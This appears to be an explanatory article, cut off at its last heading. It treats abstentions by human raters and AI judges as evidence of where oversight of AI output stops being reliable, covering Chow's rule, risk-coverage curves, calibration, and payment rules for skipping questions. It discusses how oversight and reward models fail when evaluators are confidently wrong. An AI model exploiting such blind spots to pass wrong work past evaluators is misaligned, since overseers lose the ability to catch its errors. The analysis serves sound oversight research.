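# Evaluator abstentions as evidence of where human oversight of AI stops being reliable

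## What it means for an evaluator to say "can't judge"

People who build AI systems depend on evaluators, either human raters or AI judges, to tell good outputs from bad ones. Usually the evaluator gives a definite verdict, such as "correct" or "A is better than B". Sometimes the evaluator abstains by answering "can't judge", "unsure", "skip" or "inconclusive", and this response is called an abstention.

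AI systems increasingly produce work that few people can check. Human oversight means noticing and correcting an AI system's mistakes, so it fails when the people checking the work can no longer recognize them. An evaluator who answers "can't judge" might have reached that point, but might also be tired, short of time, or looking at a badly worded question.

### One grading task

*PRM800K* (Lightman, Kosaraju, Burda and colleagues at OpenAI, 2023) contains 800,000 labels that human raters gave to individual steps of AI-written solutions to math problems. One problem asked for the greatest common factor of 20! (the product of the whole numbers from 1 to 20) and 200,000. The AI answered 320,000 instead of 40,000. Its mistake was in the third step, which gave 200,000 as 2⁵ × 10⁴, which equals 320,000. The rater gave the first two steps a 0, meaning not wrong but making no progress, and the third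 a −1, then stopped because raters labeled each solution only up to its first error. This took just over four and a half minutes.

Raters on this project could decline to give a verdict in several ways. They could flag a step they did not know how to label, which they rarely did. They could report the whole problem as broken ("bad_problem"), or abandon it under "give_up", which covered both problems that were taking too long and cases where the instructions were unclear. OpenAI's written instructions told raters to use "unsure" sparingly and to mark a step as bad if checking it would take pencil and paper. A step that was correct but slow to check could therefore enter the data as a negative verdict. Abstentions are scarce in the dataset partly because of those instructions, so their scarcity does not show that the raters found the mathematics easy.

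Lightman and colleagues used these verdicts to build a reward model, a second AI system that scores solutions. It gave the solution above about 0.01 out of 1. They also used the best version so far to choose which solutions raters would see next. If raters pass wrong steps, the reward model learns to score wrong steps highly, and any system that developers train against it may learn to produce them. The organisers guarded against this with a 30-question screening test and with gold questions, whose answers they already knew.

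Testing depends on verdicts too, because somebody has to decide what the right answers are. Ravikumar (2026), in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, cites an audit of MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test for language models, which found errors in 6.49% of questions on average and in 57% of those on virology. Developers also hand much of their grading to AI judges, which can grade thousands of outputs cheaply. Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026) point out in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* that nothing marks a wrong verdict from such a judge as unreliable, so it passes unnoticed into the next decision.

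### Why evaluators abstain

Some raters abstain because they lack the expertise to judge. A person who never learned number theory cannot tell whether a step about prime factors holds, however long they look at it. AI judges have similar trouble with recent events, rare names and specialised fields. Computer scientists who work on classifiers (programs that sort inputs into categories) call abstaining "rejection". *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes ambiguity rejection, where the input fits more than one category, from novelty rejection, where the input is unlike anything the classifier learned from. Abstaining for lack of expertise is close to novelty rejection.

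Evaluators may also abstain because they lack information rather than skill. A competent rater can't check an AI's summary without seeing the original document, but can do so easily once it is provided. Badshah and colleagues build on this distinction. Their AI judge searches the web whenever it is unsure, then grades the answer again, and only the cases that remain uncertain go to a person. This is a form of escalation, which means passing an unresolved case to another evaluator or a stronger method. If extra evidence allows the evaluator to reach a judgment, the abstention was due to missing information.

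Evaluators sometimes abstain because the question is at fault. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao et al., 2025), a survey of abstention in language models, separates questions that are ambiguous, incomplete or beyond what anyone could know from questions that a particular model can't answer. Even the best expert would abstain on an ambiguous question, and should. A rater may also choose "can't judge" after fully understanding two answers and finding them equally good. A tie is a verdict, but if the form offers only "A", "B" and "can't judge", ties end up among the abstentions.

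An evaluator may answer "can't judge" for lack of time, which is easy to confuse with lack of expertise. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 AI-written manuscripts with full or partial solutions to 372 open mathematical problems. DeMillo and Lipton (2026) argue in *The Industrialization of Noise* that human attention is too limited to keep up with such a volume. Their point holds even if every proof is correct, since a correct proof takes just as long to read. In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman says he believes results that the proof-checking program Lean has verified. But he regards that belief as an appeal to authority, and he will not say he knows OpenAI's results are true until he has studied them. He can presumably judge the papers in his own field, but doing so would take him more than an afternoon.

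Finally, a rater may not be trying. Skipping is quicker than judging, so someone on piece rates has a reason to skip anything long. Organisers can counter this with payments that make skipping the best-paid response when the rater is truly unsure. AI judges also sometimes decline because a safety policy rules out the topic. Ravikumar keeps these refusals strictly apart from abstentions due to low confidence, and anyone counting abstentions should do the same.

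Of the reasons an evaluator might say "can't judge", missing expertise is the most direct evidence of the limits of oversight. Lack of time is also evidence, but only relative to a stated time budget, and missing information is evidence only when nobody could obtain it in practice. Ambiguous questions and ties would stop any evaluator, so they reveal little about a particular evaluator's limits, and lack of effort is a problem for whoever manages the raters. A single "can't judge" button records all these reasons as the same answer. Even the more careful PRM800K form groups raters who ran out of time with raters who found the instructions unclear, though only the lack of time has much to do with how hard AI-written mathematics is to check.

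### Chow's rule

Suppose an evaluator has a best guess, and a probability p that the guess is right. Whether to state it depends on the price of a mistake and the price of an abstention. Let R_right, R_wrong and R_abstain be the rewards for a right verdict, a wrong verdict and an abstention, with costs as negative rewards. Stating the guess earns, on average,

p × R_right + (1 − p) × R_wrong,

while abstaining earns R_abstain for certain. Answering is the better choice when

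p × R_right + (1 − p) × R_wrong > R_abstain.

Collecting the terms in p gives p × (R_right − R_wrong) > R_abstain − R_wrong. A right verdict is worth more than a wrong one, so R_right − R_wrong is positive, and dividing by it leaves

p > (R_abstain − R_wrong) / (R_right − R_wrong).

The fraction on the right is the abstention threshold, the confidence below which the evaluator should abstain. If the loss is 1 for an error, 0.2 for an abstention and 0 for a right verdict, the threshold is (−0.2 + 1) / (0 + 1) = 0.8. An evaluator who is 70% sure would lose 0.3 on average by answering and 0.2 by abstaining. At 90%, the expected loss from answering falls to 0.1, so the evaluator should answer.

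Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, set out the optimum rule for when a pattern-recognition system should reject an input, now known as Chow's rule. In its original form (recounted in Dalitz, 2009, *kNN Confidence and Rejection*), the designer picks a number t, and the system rejects an input when no category has a probability of at least 1 − t. Setting t = 0.2 gives the same threshold of 0.8 as before.

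The confidence threshold for answering depends on the rewards and penalties. In Ravikumar's example, a right answer earns 1, a wrong one loses 1 and an abstention earns nothing, so the threshold is 0.5 and the evaluator should answer whenever it is more likely to be right than wrong. If a wrong answer loses 2, the threshold rises to about 0.67. Most leading benchmarks for language models give zero for both wrong answers and abstentions, which puts the threshold at zero and makes guessing always the better choice. The same is true for a rater who is paid for every verdict but not for skips. Two evaluators with identical knowledge will therefore abstain at different rates if their incentives differ, and nobody can infer ability from an abstention rate without knowing those incentives.

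It is often hard to say how bad an abstention is compared with a wrong verdict. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, give the example of an autopilot that hands control back to the driver. An organiser may find it easier to demand that at most 5% of verdicts be wrong, or that the evaluator answer at least 90% of cases. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2023), in *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers*, prove that all three approaches lead to the same kind of rule: give the best available answer if its expected loss is below some threshold and abstain if it is above. The approaches differ only in how the threshold is found. The proof assumes that the true probabilities are known, but evaluators' estimates of them are often wrong, and this can lead the rule to answer or abstain in the wrong cases.

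### Coverage, selective error and the four cells

An evaluator receives 100 AI answers, abstains on 20 and judges the other 80, getting 8 wrong. Coverage, the share of cases with a verdict, is 80%. The selective error rate, the share of verdicts that are wrong, is 8/80, or 10%. Dividing the 8 errors by all 100 cases would give 8%, but that would count every abstention as a correct verdict.

Suppose the organiser goes back to the 20 abstentions, asks for a best guess on each, and finds that 11 guesses are right and 9 are wrong. Every case then falls into one of four cells.

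| | Evaluator right | Evaluator wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Gave a verdict | 72 | 8 |
| Abstained, then guessed | 11 | 9 |

Organisers don't normally see the lower row. If they discard abstentions, they never learn whether those were well placed, and filling in even the upper row requires knowing the true answers. Here the abstentions were informative, because the evaluator would have been wrong on 45% of them, compared with 10% of the cases that got a verdict. If the evaluator had skipped 20 cases at random, both rates would have been about 17%.

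An evaluator that abstains often can still give bad verdicts. Ravikumar reproduces results for several older language models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. Claude 3 Haiku left 75.3% of the questions unanswered, got 5.1% right and 19.6% wrong, so about 79% of the answers it did give were wrong. GPT-4o attempted nearly every question, and a lower share of its answers, about 61%, were wrong. These models were answering questions rather than grading answers, but the same calculation applies to a judge.

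A single pair of figures describes one threshold. To see the whole trade-off, the organiser collects a verdict and a confidence for every case, sorts the cases from most to least confident, and computes the error rate among the top 40, the top 60, and so on up to all 100. Plotting selective error against coverage gives the risk-coverage curve. For the evaluator above, the points might be as follows, with the penalty calculated at the earlier rates of 1 per error and 0.2 per abstention.

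| Coverage | Errors | Selective error rate | Selective error rate with perfect ranking | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 17 | 17% | 17% | 17 |
| 90% | 12 | 13.3% | 7.8% | 14 |
| 80% | 8 | 10% | 0% | 12 |
| 60% | 3 | 5% | 0% | 11 |
| 40% | 1 | 2.5% | 0% | 13 |

The perfect-ranking column uses the benchmark bound from *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025). The evaluator makes 17 errors on the full set. If those were the 17 verdicts with the lowest confidence, the evaluator could abstain on them and answer the other 83 cases without a mistake. A larger gap between the real curve and this ideal one means that confidence is worse at separating right verdicts from wrong ones.

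Chow assumed that the designer knew every probability in advance. Decades later, El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, asked what a system can achieve when it has to learn from a limited sample. They adopted the term "selective classification" and described the trade-off between error and coverage, the share of inputs a system answers. At one extreme the system answers everything and accepts the resulting errors, and at the other it makes no errors and answers only as many inputs as that allows. A system can trivially avoid errors by rejecting everything, but their strategy answers whenever all the rules consistent with the training examples agree. It never errs if one of the candidate rules is exactly right, and with a finite list of candidates its rejections become rare as the sample grows. With infinitely many candidates, rejections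 may stay common. El-Yaniv and Wiener construct a case with straight-line boundaries between two classes where any system that guarantees zero error must reject every input.

Geifman and El-Yaniv brought the idea to modern neural networks in 2017. Their method takes a trained network and a target error rate, sorts a labelled sample by the network's confidence, and searches for a confidence threshold at which a statistical upper limit on the true error stays under the target. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, their network had an error rate of about 6.5% when it answered every image. With a target of 1%, it answered 78.6% of the test images and got 0.92% of those wrong. Researchers have since used the same approach to put error guarantees on AI judges.

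### Calibration and ranking

An evaluator is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that 80% of the verdicts it gives at 80% confidence are correct. The evaluator in the table is not quite calibrated. Moving from 60% to 80% coverage adds 20 verdicts, all at a stated confidence of 0.8 or more, but 5 of them are wrong, so only 75% are correct. Under the agreed penalties, the evaluator should have abstained on these 20 as well, which would have reduced the total penalty from 12 to 11.

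An evaluator can be well calibrated without being able to tell its right verdicts from its wrong ones. Ravikumar's example of good calibration is an evaluator that is right half the time and always states 50% confidence. When errors have serious consequences, Ravikumar reasonably prefers it to a system that is right 70% of the time and always reports 95%. But because each always reports the same confidence, neither system's figures help identify which verdicts are wrong. Conversely, an evaluator that states 99% confidence on every right verdict and 98% on every wrong one is very badly calibrated, but its confidence figures separate right verdicts from wrong ones perfectly.

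Rabanser and Papernot show why repairing calibration often fails to improve abstention. Suppose an organiser finds that a judge is right only 70% of the time when claiming 95% confidence, and rescales all the judge's confidence figures without changing their order. The 80 most confident cases out of 100 are still the same cases with the same errors, so the risk-coverage curve does not change. In their experiments on image classifiers, the most common rescaling method made confidence figures much more accurate but left the curve almost unchanged. Combining five separately trained networks, which does change the order, helped most. The size of these effects may not carry over to evaluators of AI output, but the argument about order doesn't depend on the experiments and applies to human raters as well.

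Calibration and ranking matter for different purposes. Chow's rule needs calibration when the threshold is fixed in advance. Using abstentions to find where an evaluator goes wrong needs ranking, because an evaluator with no sense of which verdicts are likely to be wrong will abstain as often on the ones it would get right as on the ones it would get wrong.

Ranking can also fail on unfamiliar data. When Rabanser and Papernot tested classifiers on data that differed from the training data, including tissue images from a different hospital, the curves fell further below the ideal, and the drop grew with the size of the difference. The classifiers gave wrong verdicts with high confidence, so they did not abstain. This is worrying for oversight because evaluators will have to judge new kinds of AI output.

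### The boundary of reliable oversight

The boundary of reliable oversight separates tasks where an evaluator's error rate stays below a stated level from tasks where it does not. Locating it requires specifying an evaluator, a type of task, a time budget and an error level. The evaluator in the example, with a selective error rate of 10%, is inside the boundary if the organiser can tolerate 15% and outside it if the limit is 5%. The boundary also differs between a mathematician with a month per paper and the same mathematician with an hour, and between a specialist and a newcomer with equal time.

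Coverage has to be reported beside the error rate, or an evaluator could look reliable by answering almost nothing. The evaluator in the table meets an error limit of just over 5% when the threshold is raised until it judges only 60 of the 100 cases, and someone still has to check the other 40. The type of task also has to be fairly narrow. An average error rate of 10% could come from 2% on algebra and 30% on number theory, in which case the boundary of reliable oversight would lie between the two subjects and the average would hide it.

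This definition does not involve abstentions, so whether they track the boundary is an empirical question. If an evaluator abstains more often on harder tasks for lack of expertise or time, the rise in abstentions will roughly mark where verdicts become unreliable. If the evaluator becomes confidently wrong instead, the abstention rate stays flat while errors increase, and an organiser who looks only at abstentions can't distinguish these tasks from ones the evaluator judges reliably.

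## Paying crowd workers to skip questions they are unsure of

Organisers often collect verdicts by crowdsourcing, which means splitting a large job into small tasks and paying people online a few cents for each. On Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for such work, everyone who finishes a task receives a fixed sum, and the organiser can add a bonus that varies by worker. One task might show 21 photographs of bridges and ask whether each is the Golden Gate Bridge.

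Workers usually earn in proportion to how much they complete, which by Chow's rule rewards guessing. Paying only for correct answers doesn't solve this, because guessing still gives workers a chance of being paid that skipping doesn't. *Crowdsourcing with Unsure Option* (2016) therefore concludes that organisers must pay for "unsure" as well. The amount is hard to set, because workers still guess if a skip pays too little and skip questions they could have answered if it pays too much.

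Shah and Zhou (2014), in *Double or Nothing*, worked out a payment rule that gets this balance right for any threshold the organiser chooses.

### The double-or-nothing rule

The organiser mixes a few gold questions into the task. The bonus starts at a fixed amount. Each correct answer to a gold question multiplies it by 1/T, where T is the abstention threshold, while a skip leaves it unchanged and a wrong answer reduces it to zero. The other questions don't affect the bonus, but workers can't tell them apart from the gold ones, so they have to treat every question as if it might count.

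Suppose a worker is deciding whether to answer a question, has confidence p in their best guess, and expects a bonus of E from the rest of the task. If the question is gold, the two choices are worth, on average,

skip: E

answer: p × (E/T) + (1 − p) × 0 = (p/T) × E.

Answering is worth more than skipping exactly when p is greater than T. Questions that are not gold don't affect the bonus, so the worker can treat every question as gold. The second line also grows with p, so a worker who answers does best by giving the answer they think most likely.

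In an example with T = 0.5 and three gold questions, the bonus starts at $1. Each right answer doubles it, and any wrong answer reduces it to zero. The worker is 90% sure of their answer to the first question, 70% sure of the second and 40% sure of the third.

| Questions answered | Chance that all are right | Bonus if all are right | Expected bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | $1 | $1.00 |
| First | 90% | $2 | $1.80 |
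| First and second | 63% | $4 | $2.52 |
| All three | 25.2% | $8 | $2.02 |

The best choice is to answer the two questions above 50% and skip the third. A confidence of 40% is only possible with more than two options, since the more likely of two answers has at least a 50% chance of being right. For yes-or-no questions, the organiser has to set T above one half, or no worker will have a reason to skip. Shah and Zhou used two thirds for the bridge photographs.

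### Why one mistake costs the whole bonus

Losing everything over one wrong answer seems harsh, and a gentler rule also rewards honest skipping. The organiser could divide the maximum bonus equally among the gold questions, then pay a full share for each right answer, a fraction T of a share for each skip, and nothing for each wrong answer. A worker would again do best by skipping whenever their confidence is below T.

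Shah and Zhou reject this additive rule because it pays too much to people who don't try. With the example's $8 maximum, someone who answers yes-or-no questions at random would earn $4 on average, compared with $1 under the multiplying rule. The gap widens with more gold questions, because each additional one halves the random guesser's expected bonus under the multiplying rule but leaves it at half the maximum under the additive rule.

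The "no-free-lunch" condition sounds much weaker than requiring that random guessers earn nothing. It requires a bonus of zero only when a worker has attempted at least one gold question and got every attempted one wrong. The multiplying rule is provably the only one that meets this condition and also makes it most profitable for workers to skip a question when their confidence is below T and answer when it is above T. The proof assumes that payments can't be negative, as crowdsourcing platforms require.

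The idea behind the proof is easiest to see with two gold questions. A worker whose confidence is exactly T should be indifferent between answering and skipping, so whatever happened on the other question,

T × (bonus if right) + (1 − T) × (bonus if wrong) = (bonus if skipped).

If the other answer was wrong and the worker skips this question, every attempted answer is wrong, so the right-hand side is zero. The two bonuses on the left can't be negative, so both must be zero. One wrong answer therefore reduces the bonus to zero even when the other answer is right. When the other answer was not wrong, a mistake on this question still makes the bonus zero. This leaves T × (bonus if right) = (bonus if skipped), so a right answer must pay 1/T times as much as a skip. Repeating the argument extends the result to any number of gold questions.

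Under this rule, a worker who skips everything still keeps the starting bonus. Shah and Zhou show that an organiser can't avoid this in any practical set-up. If skipping everything paid nothing, a worker who was unsure of every question would do better to guess at one, since the guess might earn a bonus.

Geng, Li and Varshney (2019), in *Prospect Theory Based Crowdsourcing for Classification in the Presence of Spammers*, work out what this means for workers who don't read the questions. A random answer to a yes-or-no gold question multiplies the expected bonus by 1/(2T), which is less than 1 when T is above one half, so these workers earn most by skipping every question. This keeps random answers out of the data, but it adds skips unrelated to the difficulty of the questions.

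### Asking how sure the worker is

The same approach works with more than one level of confidence. In one version of the bridge task, workers could mark each answer "absolutely sure" or "moderately sure", or choose "I don't know". An "absolutely sure" answer to a gold question raised the bonus by 50% if right and cancelled it if wrong. A "moderately sure" answer raised it by 40% if right and halved it if wrong.

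With these payments, "moderately sure" beats "I don't know" when p is above about 0.56, where 1.4p + 0.5(1 − p) exceeds 1. "Absolutely sure" beats "moderately sure" when p is above about 0.83, where 1.5p exceeds 1.4p + 0.5(1 − p). The organiser learns which of three ranges the worker's confidence falls into, and a moderately confident worker no longer risks the whole bonus. Shah and Zhou prove that their rule is again unique, under a version of no-free-lunch that applies when every attempted gold answer is wrong and marked with the highest confidence. More levels give finer information, but workers take longer to choose between them and their answers become noisier.

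### The Mechanical Turk experiments

Shah and Zhou tested their rules on nine tasks in 2013. They compared three versions of each task: a conventional one with no skip option and a fixed bonus per correct gold answer, one with a skip option and the multiplying rule, and one with confidence levels. Each version had 35 workers, for a total of 945 worker-task pairs. The table gives the thresholds for the version with a simple skip option.

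| Task | Questions | Gold questions | T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise the Golden Gate Bridge | 21 | 3 | 0.67 |
| Transcribe licence plates | 18 | 4 | 0.33 |
| Identify dog breeds | 85 | 7 | 0.50 |
| Identify heads of countries | 20 | 4 | 0.33 |
| Match flags to continents | 126 | 8 | 0.50 |
| Identify textures | 24 | 4 | 0.50 |
| Transcribe a blurry film certificate | 11 | 2 | 0.33 |
| Transcribe a blurry play script | 12 | 2 | 0.33 |
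| Transcribe audio clips | 10 | 2 | 0.33 |

A worker who follows the incentives skips a question about a bridge when less than 67% sure of the answer, but skips one about a licence plate only when less than 33% sure. A higher skip rate on the bridge questions would therefore not show that they were harder.

On the bridge task, workers got 7% of the questions they attempted wrong under the multiplying rule, compared with 23% under conventional pay. Average pay and time spent were almost the same. Across the nine tasks, error among attempted questions was much lower with either new rule, and total cost was similar or lower in most cases. According to slides for *Double or Nothing*, workers skipped 20% of questions for bridges and 25% for both dog breeds and text transcription, with relative reductions in error of 75%, 60% and 50%, respectively. The 75% reduction for bridges is slightly higher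 than the roughly 70% implied by the error rates in the paper.

Because skipping lowers coverage, Shah and Zhou also compared the final labels from the two versions. For the five multiple-choice tasks, they repeatedly drew 3, 5, 7, 9 or 11 workers at random and took the majority answer to each question. Both versions had the same number of workers, so the skip version had fewer votes. The 2016 journal version of *Double or Nothing* reports that the skip version still had a lower error rate in most comparisons, often at most half that of the conventional version. Majority voting ignores the information in the skips, so better ways of weighting the answers might reduce errors further.

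These results are encouraging for anyone buying labels, but they are weaker evidence that workers skipped the questions they would have got wrong. Out of every 100 bridge questions, workers under the multiplying rule skipped about 20 and got about 6 of the others wrong, while workers under conventional pay got 23 wrong. If skipping explained the whole difference, workers would have got 17 of the 20 skipped questions wrong. That is an error rate above 80% on yes-or-no questions, where tossing a coin would give 50%. More likely, the new rule also made workers more careful, or the two groups of 35 differed to begin with. Asking workers for a best guess after each skip would have helped to show how many of the skipped questions they would have got wrong.

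The design also changed several things at once. Workers with the new rule had a skip button, a different bonus, and written instructions to use the button when they were unsure. No group had the button and the instructions with ordinary pay, so some of the improvement may have come from giving people permission to skip rather than from the bonus.

The version with confidence levels gives more direct evidence that workers had at least some sense of which answers were likely to be wrong, because they were right more often on answers they marked with higher confidence. Shah and Zhou suggest that organisers could use the pattern of skips to estimate how hard each question is and send the hardest ones to an expert. This is close to using abstentions to find where oversight stops being reliable, but their experiments measured error and cost, and did not test how well skips track difficulty.

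### Do workers behave as the proof assumes?

The proof assumes that workers know how confident they are. Shah and Zhou call this an idealisation, and ran simulations in which a worker's actual chance of being right varied around their stated confidence, with a standard deviation of 0.1. Skipping helped about as much as before. But these simulated workers were overconfident about as often as they were underconfident, and consistent overconfidence is a bigger problem. With T at two thirds, a worker who feels 80% sure but is right 55% of the time will answer, expecting the bonus to grow by a fifth when on average it shrinks by more than a sixth. Because the payment rewards workers for acting on their beliefs, it doesn't lead them to skip questions when they don't suspect they are wrong.

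The proof also assumes that workers care only about their average earnings. In the earlier example, the best strategy leaves the worker with nothing 37% of the time, and a cautious person might prefer to answer only the first question. Shah and Zhou reply that a worker does tens to hundreds of tasks a day, each worth a few tens of cents, so good and bad luck soon even out.

Geng and colleagues tested this assumption with prospect theory, a model from psychology in which people feel losses more strongly than equal gains and misjudge probabilities. They treat the bonus a worker currently expects as something the worker already has, so a wrong answer counts as a loss. They assume that losing an amount hurts 2.25 times as much as gaining it pleases, the average in earlier experiments. With average values for the other parameters too, their published formula raises an intended threshold of 0.5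 to about 0.74, and rederiving the formula from their starting equations gives 0.76. The worker in the example would then skip the question they were 70% sure of, giving up 72 cents of expected bonus.

Geng and colleagues predicted this from simulations rather than experiments with workers. If the prediction is roughly right, an organiser who assumes that every skip means less than 50% confidence will underestimate what the workers know. People also differ in how much they dislike losses, so two equally able workers could skip at different rates. Comparing the same worker's skips on different kinds of question, with the same bonus at stake, avoids part of this problem.

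An organiser who knew exactly how workers valued money could correct for their caution. For instance, if satisfaction grew with the square root of the bonus, each right answer at T = 0.5 would have to quadruple the bonus instead of doubling it. Shah and Zhou prove that such a correction always exists, but it requires knowing how workers value money, which is hard to find out for an anonymous crowd.

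Finally, workers have to understand the rule and trust the organiser to follow it. Bonuses on Mechanical Turk are at the organiser's discretion, and most people in the experiments encountered the rule only briefly, with small sums at stake. Shah and Zhou did not expect them to understand it fully, and thought moderate changes to the amounts would have made little difference. In their view, the mathematical guarantee protects against cheating over the long run, when workers have had time to look for ways to cheat. The experiments therefore give little reason to think workers skipped at the exact thresholds in the table.

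### Where gold questions run out

Organisers now use gold questions in AI training as well. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) studies how to pay people who label data for language models so that they put in enough effort.

AI assistance makes it harder to get workers to skip questions they are unsure of. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) describes a result by Bastani and Cachon that paying for accuracy can become prohibitively expensive as AI suggestions become more accurate, because workers can copy the suggestions. Double or nothing has the same weakness. Suppose the confidence threshold T is 0.9 and the AI is right 97% of the time. Copying its answer multiplies the expected bonus by 0.97/0.9, or about 1.08, for each gold question, while skipping leaves the bonus unchanged. Checking the answer perfectly would raise the multiplier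 only to 1.11, which may not be worth the effort. A worker who copies never skips, even on questions they could not have judged alone, so the lack of skips reflects the AI's accuracy rather than the worker's ability to check it. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* proposes a payment scheme to prevent this incentive collapse.

A more basic limit is that an organiser can make a gold question only if someone knows the answer or can work it out. Gold questions encourage honesty on some unchecked questions because workers can't tell the two apart, as when an unchecked photograph of a bridge looks much like a checked one. But if a rater receives twenty school algebra problems and one proof of a result that was unproved last month, they can guess that the proof is not gold. Their bonus is the same whether they approve, reject or skip it. The payment rule therefore rewards honest abstention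 inside the boundary of reliable oversight, where answers are available for checking. Beyond that boundary, the organiser has to assume that raters remain honest.

That assumption may often be reasonable. The 2016 tutorial *Making Better Use of the Crowd* cites research finding that crowd workers are generally honest. But an honest rater can still be confidently wrong about a proof they don't understand, and without a known answer neither the rater nor the organiser will find out.

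Organisers can extend the bonus to some harder questions. They can insert a mistake into a correct proof, which gives them a hard question with a known answer, though real AI mistakes may be harder to spot than planted ones. They can also have a specialist spend a month on a few randomly chosen proofs, then pay the raters, who had an hour each, according to the specialist's findings. Raters would then have a reason to skip proofs that they could not judge in an hour but the specialist could judge in a month. The organiser still has nothing to base the bonus on for proofs that even the specialist can't judge.

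## Combining crowd answers when some workers skip

An organiser usually asks several people the same question and has to combine their responses into one answer. Shah and Zhou took the majority answer among the workers who responded and ignored the skips. Whether this wastes information depends on why workers skip.

Li, Vempaty and colleagues (2016), in *Multi-object Classification via Crowdsourcing with a Reject Option*, study a system that splits a choice among M categories into N yes-or-no "microtasks", where N is log₂M rounded up. In their example, workers who don't speak Hindi transcribe it and have to tell apart four consonants, roughly k, kh, g and gh. In one microtask, workers say whether the sound comes with a puff of breath. In the other, they say whether it is voiced, as g is and k is not. Together, the two answers identify the consonant. Italian doesn't use the puff of breath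 to distinguish sounds, so an Italian speaker can't hear the difference and should skip the first question. A Bengali speaker can probably answer both.

### Why skips cancel

Suppose a worker skips a microtask with probability p and, when answering, is right with probability ρ. Before anyone responds, "yes" and "no" are equally likely to be true. The organiser compares how probable the responses would be if the truth were "yes" with how probable they would be if it were "no". Each worker contributes one factor to this likelihood ratio:

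answers "yes": (1 − p)ρ / [(1 − p)(1 − ρ)] = ρ/(1 − ρ)

answers "no": (1 − p)(1 − ρ) / [(1 − p)ρ] = (1 − ρ)/ρ

skips: p/p = 1

The factors multiply as long as workers respond independently given the true answer. The skip probability disappears from every line, so the organiser can drop the skips without losing information. This probability can vary across workers and microtasks, but for a given worker and microtask it must be the same whether the true answer is "yes" or "no".

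For example, suppose a worker with 90% accuracy answers "yes", two workers with 60% accuracy answer "no", and a fourth skips. The factors are 9, 2/3, 2/3 and 1, which multiply to 4, so "yes" has a probability of 80% even though most of the answers were "no". Taking logarithms turns the product into a weighted vote in which an answer from a worker with accuracy ρ has weight log(ρ/(1 − ρ)).

Developers who combine AI judges use the same logic. Li (2026), in *Calibrate, Don't Curate*, weights judges by a version of these log-odds on four benchmarks, with panels of 38 to 174 judges. When a program can't extract a verdict from a judge's output, it records the verdict as missing and leaves it out of the calculation. Leaving it out is harmless if judges produce unreadable output equally often whichever answer is better.

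Skips that don't affect the combined answer may still show where a task is hard. Raters might skip half of all number theory problems and 5% of algebra problems, whether or not the solution is correct. The skips would then be no help in judging any single solution, but they would be good evidence that the raters find number theory harder. *Active Learning from Imperfect Labelers* (2016) makes a similar point about labelers who abstain more often near the line between two categories. A learning program can use the rise in abstentions to find that line, but it gets no help from a stretch where the rate stays at 68%.

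### Weighting workers by how much they answer

The log-odds rule requires each worker's accuracy, which an organiser rarely knows for an anonymous crowd. Li and colleagues therefore use only μ, the average accuracy of the answers that workers choose to give. A worker who answers n microtasks narrows the M categories to a smaller set, and the right category is in that set only if all n answers are right, which has probability μⁿ. Li and colleagues choose weights to put as much of the vote as possible on the right category while holding the total vote fixed, which gives each worker a weight of μ⁻ⁿ. With μ at 0.8, a worker's vote has a weight of 1.25 after one answer, 1.56 after two and 1.95 after three.

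They justify the extra weight by arguing that someone who answers more is probably more skilled. That is plausible, but their model doesn't include it. If accuracy is unrelated to how much a worker answers, the likelihood ratio gives every answer the same weight, log(μ/(1 − μ)). Their own formula for large crowds shows that with three microtasks, half of them skipped and 80% accuracy, the μ⁻ⁿ vote needs about 3% more workers to match an equally weighted count of the answers given.

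Their simulations still show large gains over majority voting, because workers in the majority-vote comparison have to guess at random on every question they would have skipped. The gains therefore come from letting workers skip. The weights should help only where workers who answer more questions are more accurate, which an organiser can check with gold questions.

Letting people skip can also waste money, since the organiser pays for responses that contain no answer. *Crowdsourcing with Unsure Option* analyses this trade-off for majority voting, with skips and answers costing the same. Without skipping, the number of workers needed grows roughly as 1/(2μ − 1)², where μ is now the average accuracy of the whole crowd. If only workers with accuracy above T answer, and they make up a share η of the crowd, it grows roughly as 1/[(2T − 1)²η]. If one worker in ten is 90% accurate and the rest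 are only slightly better than chance, for an average of 55%, the first expression gives 100 and the second about 16. In a crowd that averages 80%, with 30% of workers above 90%, the figures are about 3 and 5, so allowing skips costs more. Both comparisons assume that the less accurate workers are the ones who skip.

### Greedy workers

Weights of μ⁻ⁿ fail when some workers answer everything without trying, because these careless workers get the most influence. Li and colleagues call them greedy workers, and flat pay for each answer encourages them. With three microtasks and μ at 0.8, someone who guesses at random on all three gets a weight of 1.95, while an honest worker who skips one gets 1.56.

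Li and colleagues consider two remedies. The "oblivious" strategy keeps the same weights and relies on honest workers to outvote the guessers. The "expurgation" strategy throws out everyone who answered every microtask and adjusts the weights of the rest. Expurgation also removes some honest workers. If they skip each of three microtasks half the time, one in eight will answer all three and be thrown out.

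Which strategy works better depends on how many workers are greedy, and the organiser can estimate this from the number of complete sets of answers. If 100 honest workers would produce about 12 complete sets and the organiser receives 40, many of the extra sets probably come from guessers. In one simulation with 15 workers, the estimated threshold for switching to expurgation was a greedy share of 34%. This threshold rises when honest workers perform better and skip less. The estimates of the greedy share were somewhat high, at 26% when the true share was 20%. Both the estimate and expurgation depend on greedy workers answering every microtask, so they miss a guesser who skips one at random.

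Li and Varshney (2017), in *Optimal Crowdsourced Classification with a Reject Option in the Presence of Spammers*, use a single corrected weight instead of choosing between two strategies. Workers who answered everything get less weight when more of them are likely to be guessing. Suppose 7 of 50 workers guess on all three microtasks and another 7 skip all three, while the honest workers skip half and are right on 75% of the rest. The corrected weight then counts a complete set of answers 1.22 times as much as a single answer, compared with 1.78 times under μ⁻ⁿ. The corrected weight did best in all their simulations. The μ⁻ⁿ weights beat simple majority voting when there were few spammers but did worse when there were many.

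### Whether reported confidence improves the vote

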